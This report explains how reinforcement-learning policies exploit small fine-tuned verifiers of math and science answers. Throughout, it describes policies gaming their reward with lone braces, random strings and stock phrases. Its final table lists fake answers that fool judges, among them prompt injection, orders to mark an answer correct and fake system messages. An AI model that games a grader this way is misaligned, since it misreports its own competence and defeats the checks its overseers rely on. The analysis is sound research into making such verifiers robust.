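# How Reinforcement Learning Exploits Small Trained Verifiers of Math and Science Answers

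## What is a small trained answer verifier, and why is one used?

A small trained answer verifier is a language model of roughly 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the single task of judging whether an answer to a math or science problem matches a stored correct answer. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning, where a second language model answers many thousands of problems and earns a reward for each answer the verifier accepts. Small verifiers accept many correct answers that hand-written rules reject. Some also accept outputs that are not answers, such as a single brace, and in several training runs the second model learned to produce such outputs instead of solutions.

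### How the training loop works

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), the name comes from Tülu 3, an open recipe for training language models after pretraining, and the method became popular through DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The language model being trained is the *policy*. The stored correct answer to a problem is the *reference answer*, and the *verifier* is whatever decides whether the policy's answer matches it.

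A trigonometry problem from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) can illustrate one round of training. The task is to find β, given that α and β are acute angles, sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10. The reference answer is π/4.

1. The training program picks a batch of problems and sends each one to the policy. Huang and colleagues used batches of 1,024.
2. The policy writes several separate responses to each problem (eight in their runs), sampling at random so that the responses differ. Each response contains some reasoning and then a final answer inside a marked box.
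3. A short program cuts the final answer out of the box and drops the rest. Some verifiers skip this step and read the whole response.
4. The verifier compares the answer with the reference answer and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
5. The training algorithm changes the policy's weights so that responses with high rewards become more likely and responses with low rewards less likely. The next batch goes to the updated policy.

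The basic reward depends only on the final answer, so a response that reaches the correct answer, π/4, through bad algebra gets the same reward of 1 as one with a clean derivation. Some projects add terms to this reward. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, gave −0.5 when the program found no final answer to extract, and deducted up to 0.5 from the reward for an accepted answer whose length differed from the reference answer's.

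For step 5, most of the projects described here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against the other responses to the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \epsilon}$$

Here *G* is the number of responses to the problem, *r_i* is the reward of response *i*, mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the *G* rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result, *A_i*, is the *advantage* of response *i*. For every token in the response, GRPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. GRPO also clips this ratio to limit how far one update can move the policy. Huang and colleagues clipped it to between 0.8 and 1.28 in their runs.

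Suppose that four of eight responses to the angle problem are correct. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Suppose instead that two of the four correct responses give the angle as 45° and the verifier rejects them because it misses that 45° equals π/4. The mean drops to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. The two responses with π/4 get +1.73 and the other six, including the two with 45°, get −0.58, so the update pushes the policy away from two correct solutions. If all four correct responses gave 45°, the verifier would reject all eight responses, every advantage would be 0, and the policy would learn nothing from the problem. Wrongly accepting a response can have a larger effect. If the verifier wrongly accepts one response and rejects the other seven, the accepted response gets +2.65.

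### Where hand-written rules fail

The usual verifier in RLVR is a *rule-based verifier*, a program that strips formatting from the two answers, parses them, and compares them as strings, as numbers or by symbolic algebra. Hugging Face's Math-Verify is a widely used example.

A verifier can err by accepting a wrong answer (a *false positive*) or rejecting a correct one (a *false negative*). *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. Rule-based verifiers have excellent precision but uneven recall. Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 problems from each of four math training sets, collected 8,000 answers to them from language models, and labelled the answers with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On a sample of 1,000 answers, which included general-science questions, GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two human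 annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). They then ran three rule-based verifiers on the answers of one strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and repeated the test on WebInstruct-Verified, a set of questions from physics, finance and other fields. Precision was 0.98 or higher throughout. Recall was as follows.

| Rule-based verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
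|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl (string matching) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Math-Verify rejected more than half of the correct answers to the science questions. Its recall on math also fell as the answering model got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only strong models solve, with answers too complex for the rules to match. If they are right, recall will fall further as policies improve.

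The angle problem is one of the cases they found. Multiplying π/4 by 180/π gives 45, so π/4 and 45° are the same angle, but a program that compares only the numbers would compare about 0.785 with 45. Another problem is to count the points inside a convex polygon with *n* sides where two diagonals cross, if no three diagonals meet at one point. Every choice of four corners fixes exactly one crossing, so the reference answer is C(n,4), the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. The policy's answer was n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, which is equal because C(n,4) = n!/(4!(n−4)!) and the factor (n−4)! cancels. The rules rejected it, probably because the reference answer was written as a C with a subscript *n* and a superscript 4, which could also mean a variable raised to the fourth power.

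Answers to science questions can also contain units and ordinary sentences. Ma and colleagues show a rule-based verifier rejecting "4.9 N·m" where the reference answer is "4.9 J", although a joule is a newton-metre. Answers short enough for rules to check are also less common than one would expect from the standard benchmarks. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected exam questions for *Crossing the Reward Bridge*. Only 60.3% of the math problems and 45.4% of the questions from a wide range of college subjects had a single numerical term as their answer.

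When a rule-based verifier rejects correct answers, the policy can lose training signal. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had two large language models re-judge 226,000 math responses that a rule-based program called Prime Verifier had rejected. Both models judged 38.5% of the responses correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found one error. In the early batches of a GRPO run, Prime Verifier accepted no responses for about half of the problems. By the large models' labels, 35% of the problems had no correct response. For about 15% of the problems, then, the policy had found a correct answer but learned nothing from it because every response received a reward of 0.

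Some of these errors come from bad configuration, and better rules would help. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common math verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically equivalent to the reference. Rules also occasionally accept wrong answers. The same audit found one program that accepted an answer off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or larger.

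Gupta and Joshi also give a simple way to weigh the two errors. Let ρ⁺ be the probability that a wrong answer receives a 1, and ρ⁻ the probability that a correct answer receives a 0. A correct answer then earns on average 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one ρ⁺, and the gap between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-}$$

With ρ⁺ near zero and a recall of 0.47, *J* is a little under one half. The reward still favors correct answers, but about half as strongly as a perfect verifier's would. This holds only if the verifier's errors are random within each class of answer. Actual verifiers' errors depend on how the response is written. For example, a policy that habitually writes angles in degrees will lose its reward every time the reference is in radians.

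### Why the replacement is small

A language model with basic scientific knowledge, such as what a joule is, can correct most of these failures. Ma and colleagues write that a model like Google's Gemini 2.0 would be ideal for grading but costs too much for large-scale training. A training step with 1,024 problems and eight responses to each produces 8,192 responses, so a 700-step run, such as one by Huang and colleagues, produces about 5.7 million. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) paid $13.09 to grade a test set of about 6,000 responses with GPT-4o. At that rate, grading a 700-step run would cost around $12,000, and the policy would have to wait for the grades at every step. A verifier that runs on the same machines as the policy avoids this bill but takes up memory there, which *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) lists among the reasons to do without a verifier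 model. Researchers are therefore interested in verifiers with only one or two billion parameters.

A *hybrid verifier* reduces computation further by having a language model recheck only the answers that a rule-based verifier rejects. The rules are fast and their acceptances are reliable, so the model is used only to look for false negatives. Any new false positives must come from the model. Huang and colleagues built a hybrid from Math-Verify and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a general reasoning model that they had not yet fine-tuned for judging. It added 25.7% to training time and raised the policy's average score on six math benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. Xu and colleagues used their own 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, TinyV, to recheck answers rejected by Prime Verifier, with an overhead of only 6%. Policies trained with TinyV scored up to 10 percentage points higher on a benchmark of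 problems whose answers are hard for rules to check.

Much of the gap in overhead probably comes from the amount of text each model generates. A *generative verifier*, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, writes out reasoning before it gives a verdict. A *discriminative verifier* gives a verdict or score directly, as TinyV does by outputting only "True" or "False". Xu and colleagues also trained a version of TinyV that reasons first, but left it out of their main experiments because it was too slow. The usual argument for written reasoning is that it improves accuracy. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), an early comparison of the two designs, models that reasoned before answering "Yes" or "No" were better at picking out correct solutions than models that answered immediately.

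Papers do not use the term "generative verifier" consistently. *Generative Verifiers* uses it for both designs, since both produce the verdict as ordinary text, and Su and colleagues call their model generative although it outputs a single digit. This report classifies verifiers only by whether they reason before giving a verdict.

### The verifiers and how their developers built them

Seven small verifiers, or families of them, recur in the research. Ma and colleagues built general-verifier, Chen and colleagues xVerify, Xu and colleagues TinyV, and Su and colleagues a 7-billion-parameter model that others call the Multi-sub RM (reward model). *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the verifier of the same name, and *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced VerifyRM. Huang and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B for their own experiments. All seven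 receive both the question and the reference answer.

| Verifier | Parameters | Base model | Training data | What it reads of the response | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| general-verifier | 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Answers and judgments from Gemini 2.0 | Extracted answer | Reasoning, then true or false |
| xVerify | 0.5B to 32B (14 models) | Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and others | 43,204 examples with labels from GPT-4o and human annotators | Whole response | Correct or incorrect |
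| CompassVerifier | 3B, 7B, 32B | Qwen2.5 | Filtered model responses, rewritten formulas, examples of typical judging errors | Whole response | Correct, incorrect or invalid |
| TinyV | 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 159,000 examples with labels from large models | Extracted answer | True or false |
| Multi-sub RM | 7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 160,000 judgments by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Last line | 0 or 1, or a probability |
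| VerifyRM-1.5B | 1.5B | An instruction-tuned language model with a new scoring layer | 58,700 examples on which Math-Verify and Qwen3-4B agree | Whole response | Score between 0 and 1 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | About 20,000 of the base model's own judgments, filtered by GPT-4o | Extracted answer | Reasoning, then 1 or 0 |

Only general-verifier and R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B are generative. A larger model almost always provides the training labels, so the small verifier learns to imitate that model's verdicts while using much less compute.

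While building a dataset, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 write eight candidate solutions to each question so that they could discard questions that were too easy or unsolvable. They then trained general-verifier on those answers and Gemini's verdicts on them. In a sample of 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct, general-verifier accepted 78.7% and a rule-based verifier accepted 22.2%. The comparison somewhat favors general-verifier, because it was trained on Gemini's judgments. The test also doesn't measure false positives, because the sample included only answers that Gemini had accepted.

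Chen and colleagues designed xVerify for grading benchmarks, and others later tried it as a source of reward. xVerify's training examples come from 15 language models answering questions from 17 datasets. GPT-4o labelled every example twice, and people checked the harder math problems and the cases where the two labels differed. The developers also added mathematically equivalent versions of the answers and reworded the closing sentences of responses in more than a thousand ways, so that the verifier would tolerate differences in format.

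CompassVerifier is the only one of the seven with a third verdict, "invalid", besides correct and incorrect. Liu and colleagues started from over 1.3 million responses and discarded those on which three general models agreed, because they were too easy to be useful for training. They gave the "invalid" label to the many responses that were cut off, endlessly repetitive or refusals to answer. General models did much worse on this class than on ordinary right and wrong answers. Liu and colleagues argue that such responses need separate treatment because they are especially prone to reward hacking.

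Half of the examples in TinyV's training set are labeled "True" and half "False". Some are real answers that Prime Verifier had rejected, and others are artificial ones that a large model made by rewriting reference answers in other notations. Su and colleagues instead took their examples from a live training run, in which a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on 40,000 problems with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as its verifier. They kept all 160,000 responses with the large model's judgments. They hoped that responses from a changing policy, including their formatting noise, would make the small verifier more robust.

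To build VerifyRM's training set, Hong and colleagues labelled 65,000 responses with both Math-Verify and Qwen3-4B, a general language model, and kept only those on which the two agreed. This gives clean labels with little effort, but it also means that Math-Verify accepts every example labelled "correct". Correct answers that rules wrongly reject are the main reason to train a verifier, yet they never appear in the training set as correct. On VerifyBench, a public test set for verifiers, Math-Verify accepted only 63% of correct answers, so the filter removes many correct answers.

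To train R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, Huang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answer 1,000 problems from DeepScaleR, a math training set, eight times each. GPT-4o labelled whether each answer matched the reference. The small base model then judged each answer eight times, writing out its reasoning. The researchers discarded duplicates and every judgment that disagreed with GPT-4o's label, then fine-tuned the same small model for three passes on the remaining pieces of reasoning, about 20,000 in all. This technique, called rejection fine-tuning, was meant to make the model's judgments shorter and more focused, since before this training, it tended to overthink simple comparisons.

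### Training reward and oracle reward

The *training reward* is the reward that the verifier gives during a run. Its average can rise because the policy is solving more problems or because it is producing more false positives, and the reward curve doesn't show which. Researchers therefore compute an *oracle reward* by scoring the same outputs with a stronger judge that the policy does not train against. At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 training problems, had the policy answer them, and scored the answers with GPT-4o. A training reward that rises while the oracle reward stays flat or falls indicates *reward hacking*, in which the policy earns more reward by exploiting the verifier's errors without giving more correct answers.

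## What happened when policies were trained against these verifiers?

Two research groups trained policies against small verifiers they had built, and both reported failures. Huang and colleagues trained against R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B on three sets of problems. In all three runs, the policy found wrong answers that the verifier accepted, and the training reward diverged from the oracle reward. Hong and colleagues trained two policies against VerifyRM-1.5B, and both finished worse at math than they had started.

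### Three runs against R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B

The policy in these runs was the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, without the usual training to follow instructions. Huang and colleagues trained it with GRPO and allowed up to 8,192 tokens per response. Many projects add a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model, but they set it to zero in these runs. GRPO's clipping still limited each update, but nothing held the policy near its starting point over hundreds of updates.

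The hybrid verifier used R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B to recheck Math-Verify's results. For comparison, the researchers trained a policy on each dataset with Math-Verify alone, and others with a different model doing the rechecking. They expected R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B to beat the untuned model it came from, because fine-tuning had improved its precision and recall on labelled answers.

| Training problems | Rewards diverge | Test | Before training | Math-Verify alone | Hybrid with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B |
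|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (math) | about step 450 | six math benchmarks | 41.0 | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (math) | step 400 | six math benchmarks | 41.0 | 58.7 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (physics, finance and other fields) | about step 200 | GPQA-Diamond | 36.4 | 41.4 | 35.9 |

The math scores are averages over the six benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint, which matters a good deal for how to read them.

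On DeepScaleR, the training reward and the oracle reward rose and fell together for about 450 steps. Then the training reward surged but the oracle reward did not. The policy had started to give a single brace or a long string of random characters as its final answer. Its benchmark accuracy dropped, and the run eventually collapsed. Even the run's best checkpoint scored only 0.6 points higher than the best checkpoint from the run with Math-Verify alone. The hybrid with the untuned model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, reached 57.3 and showed no sign of hacking.

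Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the verifier easier to exploit, but they also wrote different prompts for the two models, which could explain this difference. The fine-tuned verifier received a longer prompt containing the question, the two answers and a list of steps to follow. The prompt for untuned models left out the question and included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers, with a random string as the example. The longer prompt had no such instruction, and the published examples of the exploit show the fine-tuned verifier using it. If the untuned model kept its own prompt during training, it had an explicit warning about one of the two exploits that worked on the fine-tuned verifier. A run with the prompts swapped would separate the two explanations.

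The Skywork-OR1 run lasted 700 steps, and the rewards diverged at step 400. This time, even the best checkpoint scored lower on all six benchmarks than the policy trained with Math-Verify alone. The largest difference was on AIME 2024, a high-school competition, where it scored 16.8 and the Math-Verify policy scored 22.6.

A model-based verifier can help most on WebInstruct-Verified, where Math-Verify rejects more than half of the correct answers. The policy also exploited the verifier soonest there. After about 200 steps, the training reward rose above the oracle reward, and the gap reached about 0.2. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, stalled and then declined, ending at 35.9%, about the same as before training.

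The GPQA-Diamond scores are limited evidence because the benchmark has only 198 questions. The difference between 35.9% and 36.4% is one question, and the policy trained with Math-Verify alone was ahead by only eleven questions. Each score has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. Chance could explain the whole difference, so the evidence that something went wrong in this run comes mostly from the rewards.

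### What the oracle reward establishes

The gap between the two rewards has a simple interpretation. The training reward is the share of responses that the verifier accepts, whether they are correct or wrong. If the oracle makes no mistakes, the oracle reward is the share that are correct, whether the verifier accepts them or not. Correct responses that the verifier accepts count in both, so they cancel:

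$$R_{\text{training}} - R_{\text{oracle}} = P(\text{wrong and accepted}) - P(\text{correct and rejected})$$

A gap of 0.2 therefore means that at least one in five responses was wrong but earned the reward. The true share is higher if the verifier also rejected some correct answers. Math-Verify accepts very few wrong answers, so the small model must have accepted nearly all of the wrong answers that were rewarded. Chance can't explain a gap this large, because each oracle reward is an average over 1,000 answers and has a standard error of at most 0.016. In a run on DeepScaleR with a verifier that the policy did not exploit, the gap never exceeded 0.004.

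The formula also shows that false positives and false negatives push the gap in opposite directions, so a policy could earn some reward from wrong answers while the two curves still coincide. A gap near zero rules out large-scale hacking but not its early stages.

The oracle in these runs was GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can itself be fooled. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which GPT-4o wrongly accepted, on average, 14.6% of submissions that contained only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase in place of an answer. Huang and colleagues also used GPT-4o's labels to filter the verifier's fine-tuning data, so the two models may well make some of the same mistakes. Both problems would inflate the oracle reward on exploited outputs and hide part of the hacking.

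The gap could be an illusion only if GPT-4o wrongly rejected many correct answers. That seems unlikely to explain the curves, because GPT-4o would have rejected such answers from the first step and in the comparison runs too, yet the gap opened only in the runs with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B and only after hundreds of steps. On DeepScaleR, benchmark accuracy also fell, and Huang and colleagues measured it with a rule-based program instead of GPT-4o. The hacking is therefore well established, though its exact extent is less certain.

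*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied medical and science responses that a verifier grades against a list of criteria. It compared the training reward with the majority vote of several reference judges, which should be more reliable than a single judge. A policy trained against GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the panel on 76–82% of judgments, peaked at step 200. A policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%, improved until the end of its run, although the panel still rejected some of its newly earned credit. Panels are also limited by the errors their judges share. In one analysis that Gupta and Joshi review, nine frontier judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

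### Two runs against VerifyRM-1.5B

In August 2025 Hong and colleagues reported a faster and deeper collapse when the verifier stayed fixed during training. This was the baseline for their main proposal, which was to keep retraining the verifier while the policy learns. In the baseline, VerifyRM-1.5B supplied the whole reward, without a rule-based check first.

The two policies were Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so the verifier was about as large as the models it graded. Both trained with GRPO for ten passes over 10,000 problems from DeepMath, a set of difficult math problems, with 16 responses per problem. Unlike Huang and colleagues, Hong and colleagues used a KL penalty, with a small coefficient of 0.001, but it did not prevent the failure.

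Around step 120 of the plotted run, the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 and accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark collapsed. The researchers did not compute an oracle reward or show any of the outputs that earned the high reward. They infer hacking from the two curves, which is a safe inference because a true reward near 1.0 would mean that a very small model had learned to solve almost every training problem. In the run where they kept updating the verifier, the reward stayed around 0.5.

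The benchmark scores below are percentages, averaged over eight attempts at each problem. "Rules" means a policy trained with Math-Verify as the only verifier.

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen, rules | Qwen, VerifyRM | Llama before | Llama, rules | Llama, VerifyRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.1 | 76.4 | 30.8 | 50.4 | 56.6 | 36.3 |
| SVAMP | 84.6 | 87.3 | 72.0 | 71.3 | 72.2 | 59.4 |
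| MATH500 | 54.6 | 57.6 | 29.7 | 29.6 | 34.2 | 20.7 |
| OlympiadBench (English) | 20.2 | 23.3 | 1.4 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 0.2 |
| Math Odyssey | 39.3 | 42.8 | 11.9 | 34.8 | 40.0 | 7.4 |
| Average of the five | 54.6 | 57.5 | 29.2 | 38.5 | 42.2 | 24.8 |

The policies lost the most on competition problems. Both lost more than 90% of their original score on OlympiadBench, but less than 20% on SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems. They may have learned to cheat on problems that resembled the difficult ones in DeepMath while still answering many easy ones normally, but this is a guess without the outputs.

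The averages in the table come from the five scores above them, and one of them differs sharply from the published figure. Hong and colleagues give the Qwen policy trained against VerifyRM an average of 38.91, but its five scores average 29.2. A misprint in one of the five scores can't account for this. To bring the average up to 38.91, a single score would have to be almost 49 points higher, which would put it above every other result for that benchmark in the paper, and in the case of SVAMP above 100%. The mistake is therefore most likely in the average. (The published average for the same model before training, 54.93, is also slightly off. The scores give 54.6.)

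Hong and colleagues describe the fall from 54.93 to 38.91 as a 16% relative decrease, but it is a fall of 16 percentage points, or 29% in relative terms. The individual scores instead show a loss of about 25 points, almost half of the policy's original accuracy. The project's web page repeats both the average and the 16%. The Llama policy's averages do match its individual scores, and it lost about 14 points, or 36%.

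### Why the best checkpoint hides the damage

The two groups' tables show very different results, and much of the difference comes from the choice of checkpoint. The Qwen policy trained against VerifyRM lost 25 points, while the policy that exploited R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B on DeepScaleR gained almost 15 points over its starting model and scored slightly higher than the one trained with rules. In their math tables, Huang and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, and a policy is normally at its best before it starts hacking. The second policy's score of 55.6 therefore probably comes from before the divergence, and its collapse appears only in their plots.

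The VerifyRM run shows how reporting the best checkpoint can hide a collapse. Just before it collapsed, the Qwen policy scored about 58% on MATH500, matching the policy trained with Math-Verify. If Hong and colleagues had reported the best checkpoint, their table would have shown 58% instead of 29.7%, and the fixed verifier would have looked like a good source of reward.

Choosing the best of many checkpoints also favors lucky scores. In an earlier version of their paper, Huang and colleagues reported an average of 58.1 for the best DeepScaleR checkpoint from the hacked run, close to the 58.3 for the untuned verifier. The average was that high mostly because of a score of 77.5% on AMC 2023, whose 40 problems the policy had attempted once each. When the researchers averaged over 32 attempts at each problem, the AMC score fell to 62.2% and the policy's overall average to 55.6.

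Even the remaining lead of 0.6 points over Math-Verify depends on how the benchmarks are graded. The earlier version also reports scores from GPT-4o instead of the rule-based program. On Minerva Math, whose answers the rules often misjudge, the policy trained with rules scored 53.3% when graded by GPT-4o, and the hacked run's policy scored 47.1%. The hacked run's best checkpoint falls about one point behind the policy trained with rules if we use the 32-attempt averages for AMC 2023 and GPT-4o's scores for the other benchmarks.

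Developers can avoid this problem by stopping early and keeping the best checkpoint if they have a trustworthy test of the skill being trained. Competition math has plenty of such tests. But developers use model-based verifiers largely for subjects where rules can't check the answers, and trustworthy tests are harder to find there. Choosing by training reward instead would select a hacked checkpoint, because those have the highest training reward.

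### Failures with other learned verifiers

Several groups have seen policies exploit other kinds of learned verifier. The two examples here come from Gupta and Joshi's review. A *process reward model* scores the individual steps of a solution, but some projects use one to grade the whole solution. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a policy this way, its GSM8K score fell from 71.1 to 31.2, about as much as the Qwen policy's score fell under VerifyRM. Zhao and colleagues trained a policy against a language model judge that was easily swayed by the opening words of a response. Eventually, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:".

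Plesner and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter verifier with a 30-billion-parameter one. The policy's best reward was 0.704 with the smaller verifier and 0.871 with the larger. Gupta and Joshi class the run with the smaller verifier as a plateau, meaning that the true reward stalls while the training reward continues to rise. A plateau is easier to miss than a collapse because the policy still looks competent and loses only the progress it would have made with a better verifier.

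*Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools, describes training an agent with the benchmark's verifier as a source of reward. Part of that verifier is a language model judge. In search tasks, the agent learned to put increasingly complicated code into its tool calls until the judge was overwhelmed and accepted them. The exploit resembles the random characters that fooled R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, but the judge was not a small model fine-tuned to compare answers, so the case is weak evidence of how often such models fail.

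### How much a single run can show

Neither Huang and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues report repeating a run with different random seeds. A likely reason is the compute required, since each of Huang and colleagues' runs used 32 H100 GPUs for about three days.

Repeating a training run matters because a policy has to sample an exploit by chance before it can learn to use it. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Li and colleagues trained policies on the MATH dataset with ten different seeds against a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts. Five of the ten collapsed, mostly into giving empty outputs, so someone who ran the experiment only once would have had an even chance of concluding that the judge was safe.

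The published failures hold up fairly well against the worry that results vary by chance from run to run. The policy exploited R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B on all three datasets, which would happen one time in eight if each run had only an even chance of failing. VerifyRM failed with two policies from different model families. The runs without hacking are weaker evidence. Huang and colleagues report a single run with the untuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on DeepScaleR, and even a judge as fragile as Li and colleagues' would be expected to produce a clean run half the time.

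## Which outputs do the verifiers wrongly accept?

During training, policies found some of the wrong outputs that verifiers accept and learned to repeat them. Researchers wrote others by hand to test verifiers. The hand-written outputs show that a weakness exists, but not that a policy can reach it in training. Their advantage is that researchers can give the same list to every verifier and compare the results.

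### Exploits that policies found

Huang and colleagues published one example of each of the two main exploits against R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B (a lone brace and random text), with the verifier's full response to each.

In the example with the brace, the problem is to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30. The reference answer is 0.3, and the policy's final answer is "{". The verifier's reasoning describes this answer as a set whose only element is 0.3, and then refers to it as {0.3}. It states that a set with one element is equivalent to that element, using {5} and 5 as an illustration. It gives no reason for an exception and ends with the verdict 1.

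The rule itself does little harm, since many human graders would also accept {0.3} for 0.3. The serious error comes earlier, when the verifier turns the lone brace into {0.3}. The policy's answer contains no number, so the obvious source of the 0.3 is the reference answer, which appears just above it in the prompt. If so, the verifier completed the policy's answer with the reference answer and then compared the two, which guaranteed a match. But the verifier may instead have calculated 0.3 from the question, which was also in the prompt, by adding the three fractions, each equal to 0.1. Running the same prompt with a false reference answer, such as 0.7, would help distinguish these explanations.

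The example with random text involves a much harder problem, which defines a function by an equation and requires counting the different values a sum of 4,039 terms can take. The reference answer is 2039191. The policy answered with nearly 200 random letters, digits and punctuation marks. In its reasoning, the verifier began a sentence about whether this answer matches, copied the whole string into it, and stopped mid-sentence without mentioning the reference answer. It then stated without explanation that the two answers are equivalent and again gave a verdict of 1.

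Here the verifier wrote no comparison. Copying meaningless text may have disrupted the model, causing it to default to the most common verdict in its fine-tuning data. That verdict was probably "equivalent", since the strong model whose answers it was trained to judge presumably solved most of the problems.

Neither transcript proves why the verifier accepted the output. Each is a single case the researchers chose as an illustration, and a language model's written reasoning may not determine its verdict. The text about {0.3} could be a justification for a verdict the model would have given anyway. One could test the explanation for the random text by cutting the verifier's reasoning short on ordinary wrong answers and counting how many it then accepts.

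In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) report a related exploit against general-verifier. Their ten-seed experiment used a large untuned model as the judge, but they also ran five seeds with general-verifier providing the reward. In each of these runs, they trained a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on 500 MATH problems for 500 steps, producing 8,000 outputs. All five runs collapsed, and about half of the outputs were false positives. The policy's solutions broke off early or never gave an answer. General-verifier then produced an answer in its own reasoning and approved the response.

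This resembles the case of the brace, because in both the verifier supplied what the policy had left out. The count of false positives is rough, because Li and colleagues treated an output as correct only if it contained the reference answer verbatim or an equal number, so a correct answer in another notation counted as a false positive. But notation can't explain around 4,000 false positives per seed, because the same method gave an average of 42 when the reward came from a judge that the researchers had retrained to resist such exploits.

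How Li and colleagues used general-verifier may matter more. It was built to read short extracted answers, but they appear to have given it whole responses. Ma and colleagues penalized missing answers, so a solution without one would have lowered the policy's reward in their setup. Huang and colleagues, who also passed general-verifier only the extracted answer, saw no hacking in their runs with it. The collapse may therefore be due as much to the missing extraction step as to the verifier.

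VerifyRM-1.5B is missing from this catalogue because Hong and colleagues did not show the outputs that fooled it.

### Huang and colleagues' thirteen types of fake answer

After their training runs, Huang and colleagues tested a range of verifiers on 13 types of fake answer to 471 problems from DeepScaleR. Two types, single symbols and random text, came from the training runs, and the researchers devised the other eleven. Most types have several variants. For each problem, the researchers picked one variant of each type at random, so every verifier judged 6,123 fake answers. The table gives the percentage that each of the four fine-tuned verifiers accepted.

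| Type | Content of the fake answer | R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | general-verifier | xVerify-3B | xVerify-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prefixes | An AI's assurance that the answer is correct | 35.0 | 22.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| System prompt mimicry | A fake system message | 32.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Empty symbols | A single brace, comma, hyphen or similar mark | 29.5 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
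| Answer explanation | A claim to be correct, with a vague justification | 27.6 | 28.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Unicode confusables | Text in look-alike characters | 24.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Instruction hijacking | An order to mark the answer correct | 23.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Prompt injection | An imitation of a verifier's verdict | 16.1 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| HTML and Markdown | A claim to be correct, inside web markup | 15.5 | 7.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
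| Simple words | One word of approval | 11.5 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gibberish | 1,000 random characters | 10.6 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Mixed language | Text containing Chinese | 6.8 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| LaTeX notation | A verdict in mathematical typesetting | 5.9 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Answer repetition | A word of approval or a verdict, many times over | 5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Average** | | **18.8** | **7.7** | **0.4** | **0.1** |

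Of the 6,123 fake answers, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted about 1,150, xVerify-3B 23, and xVerify-0.5B only five. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, whose average was 12.3% before fine-tuning, was somewhat vulnerable to every type. General-verifier accepted many vague justifications, assurances from an AI and random strings, but less than 8% of any other type.

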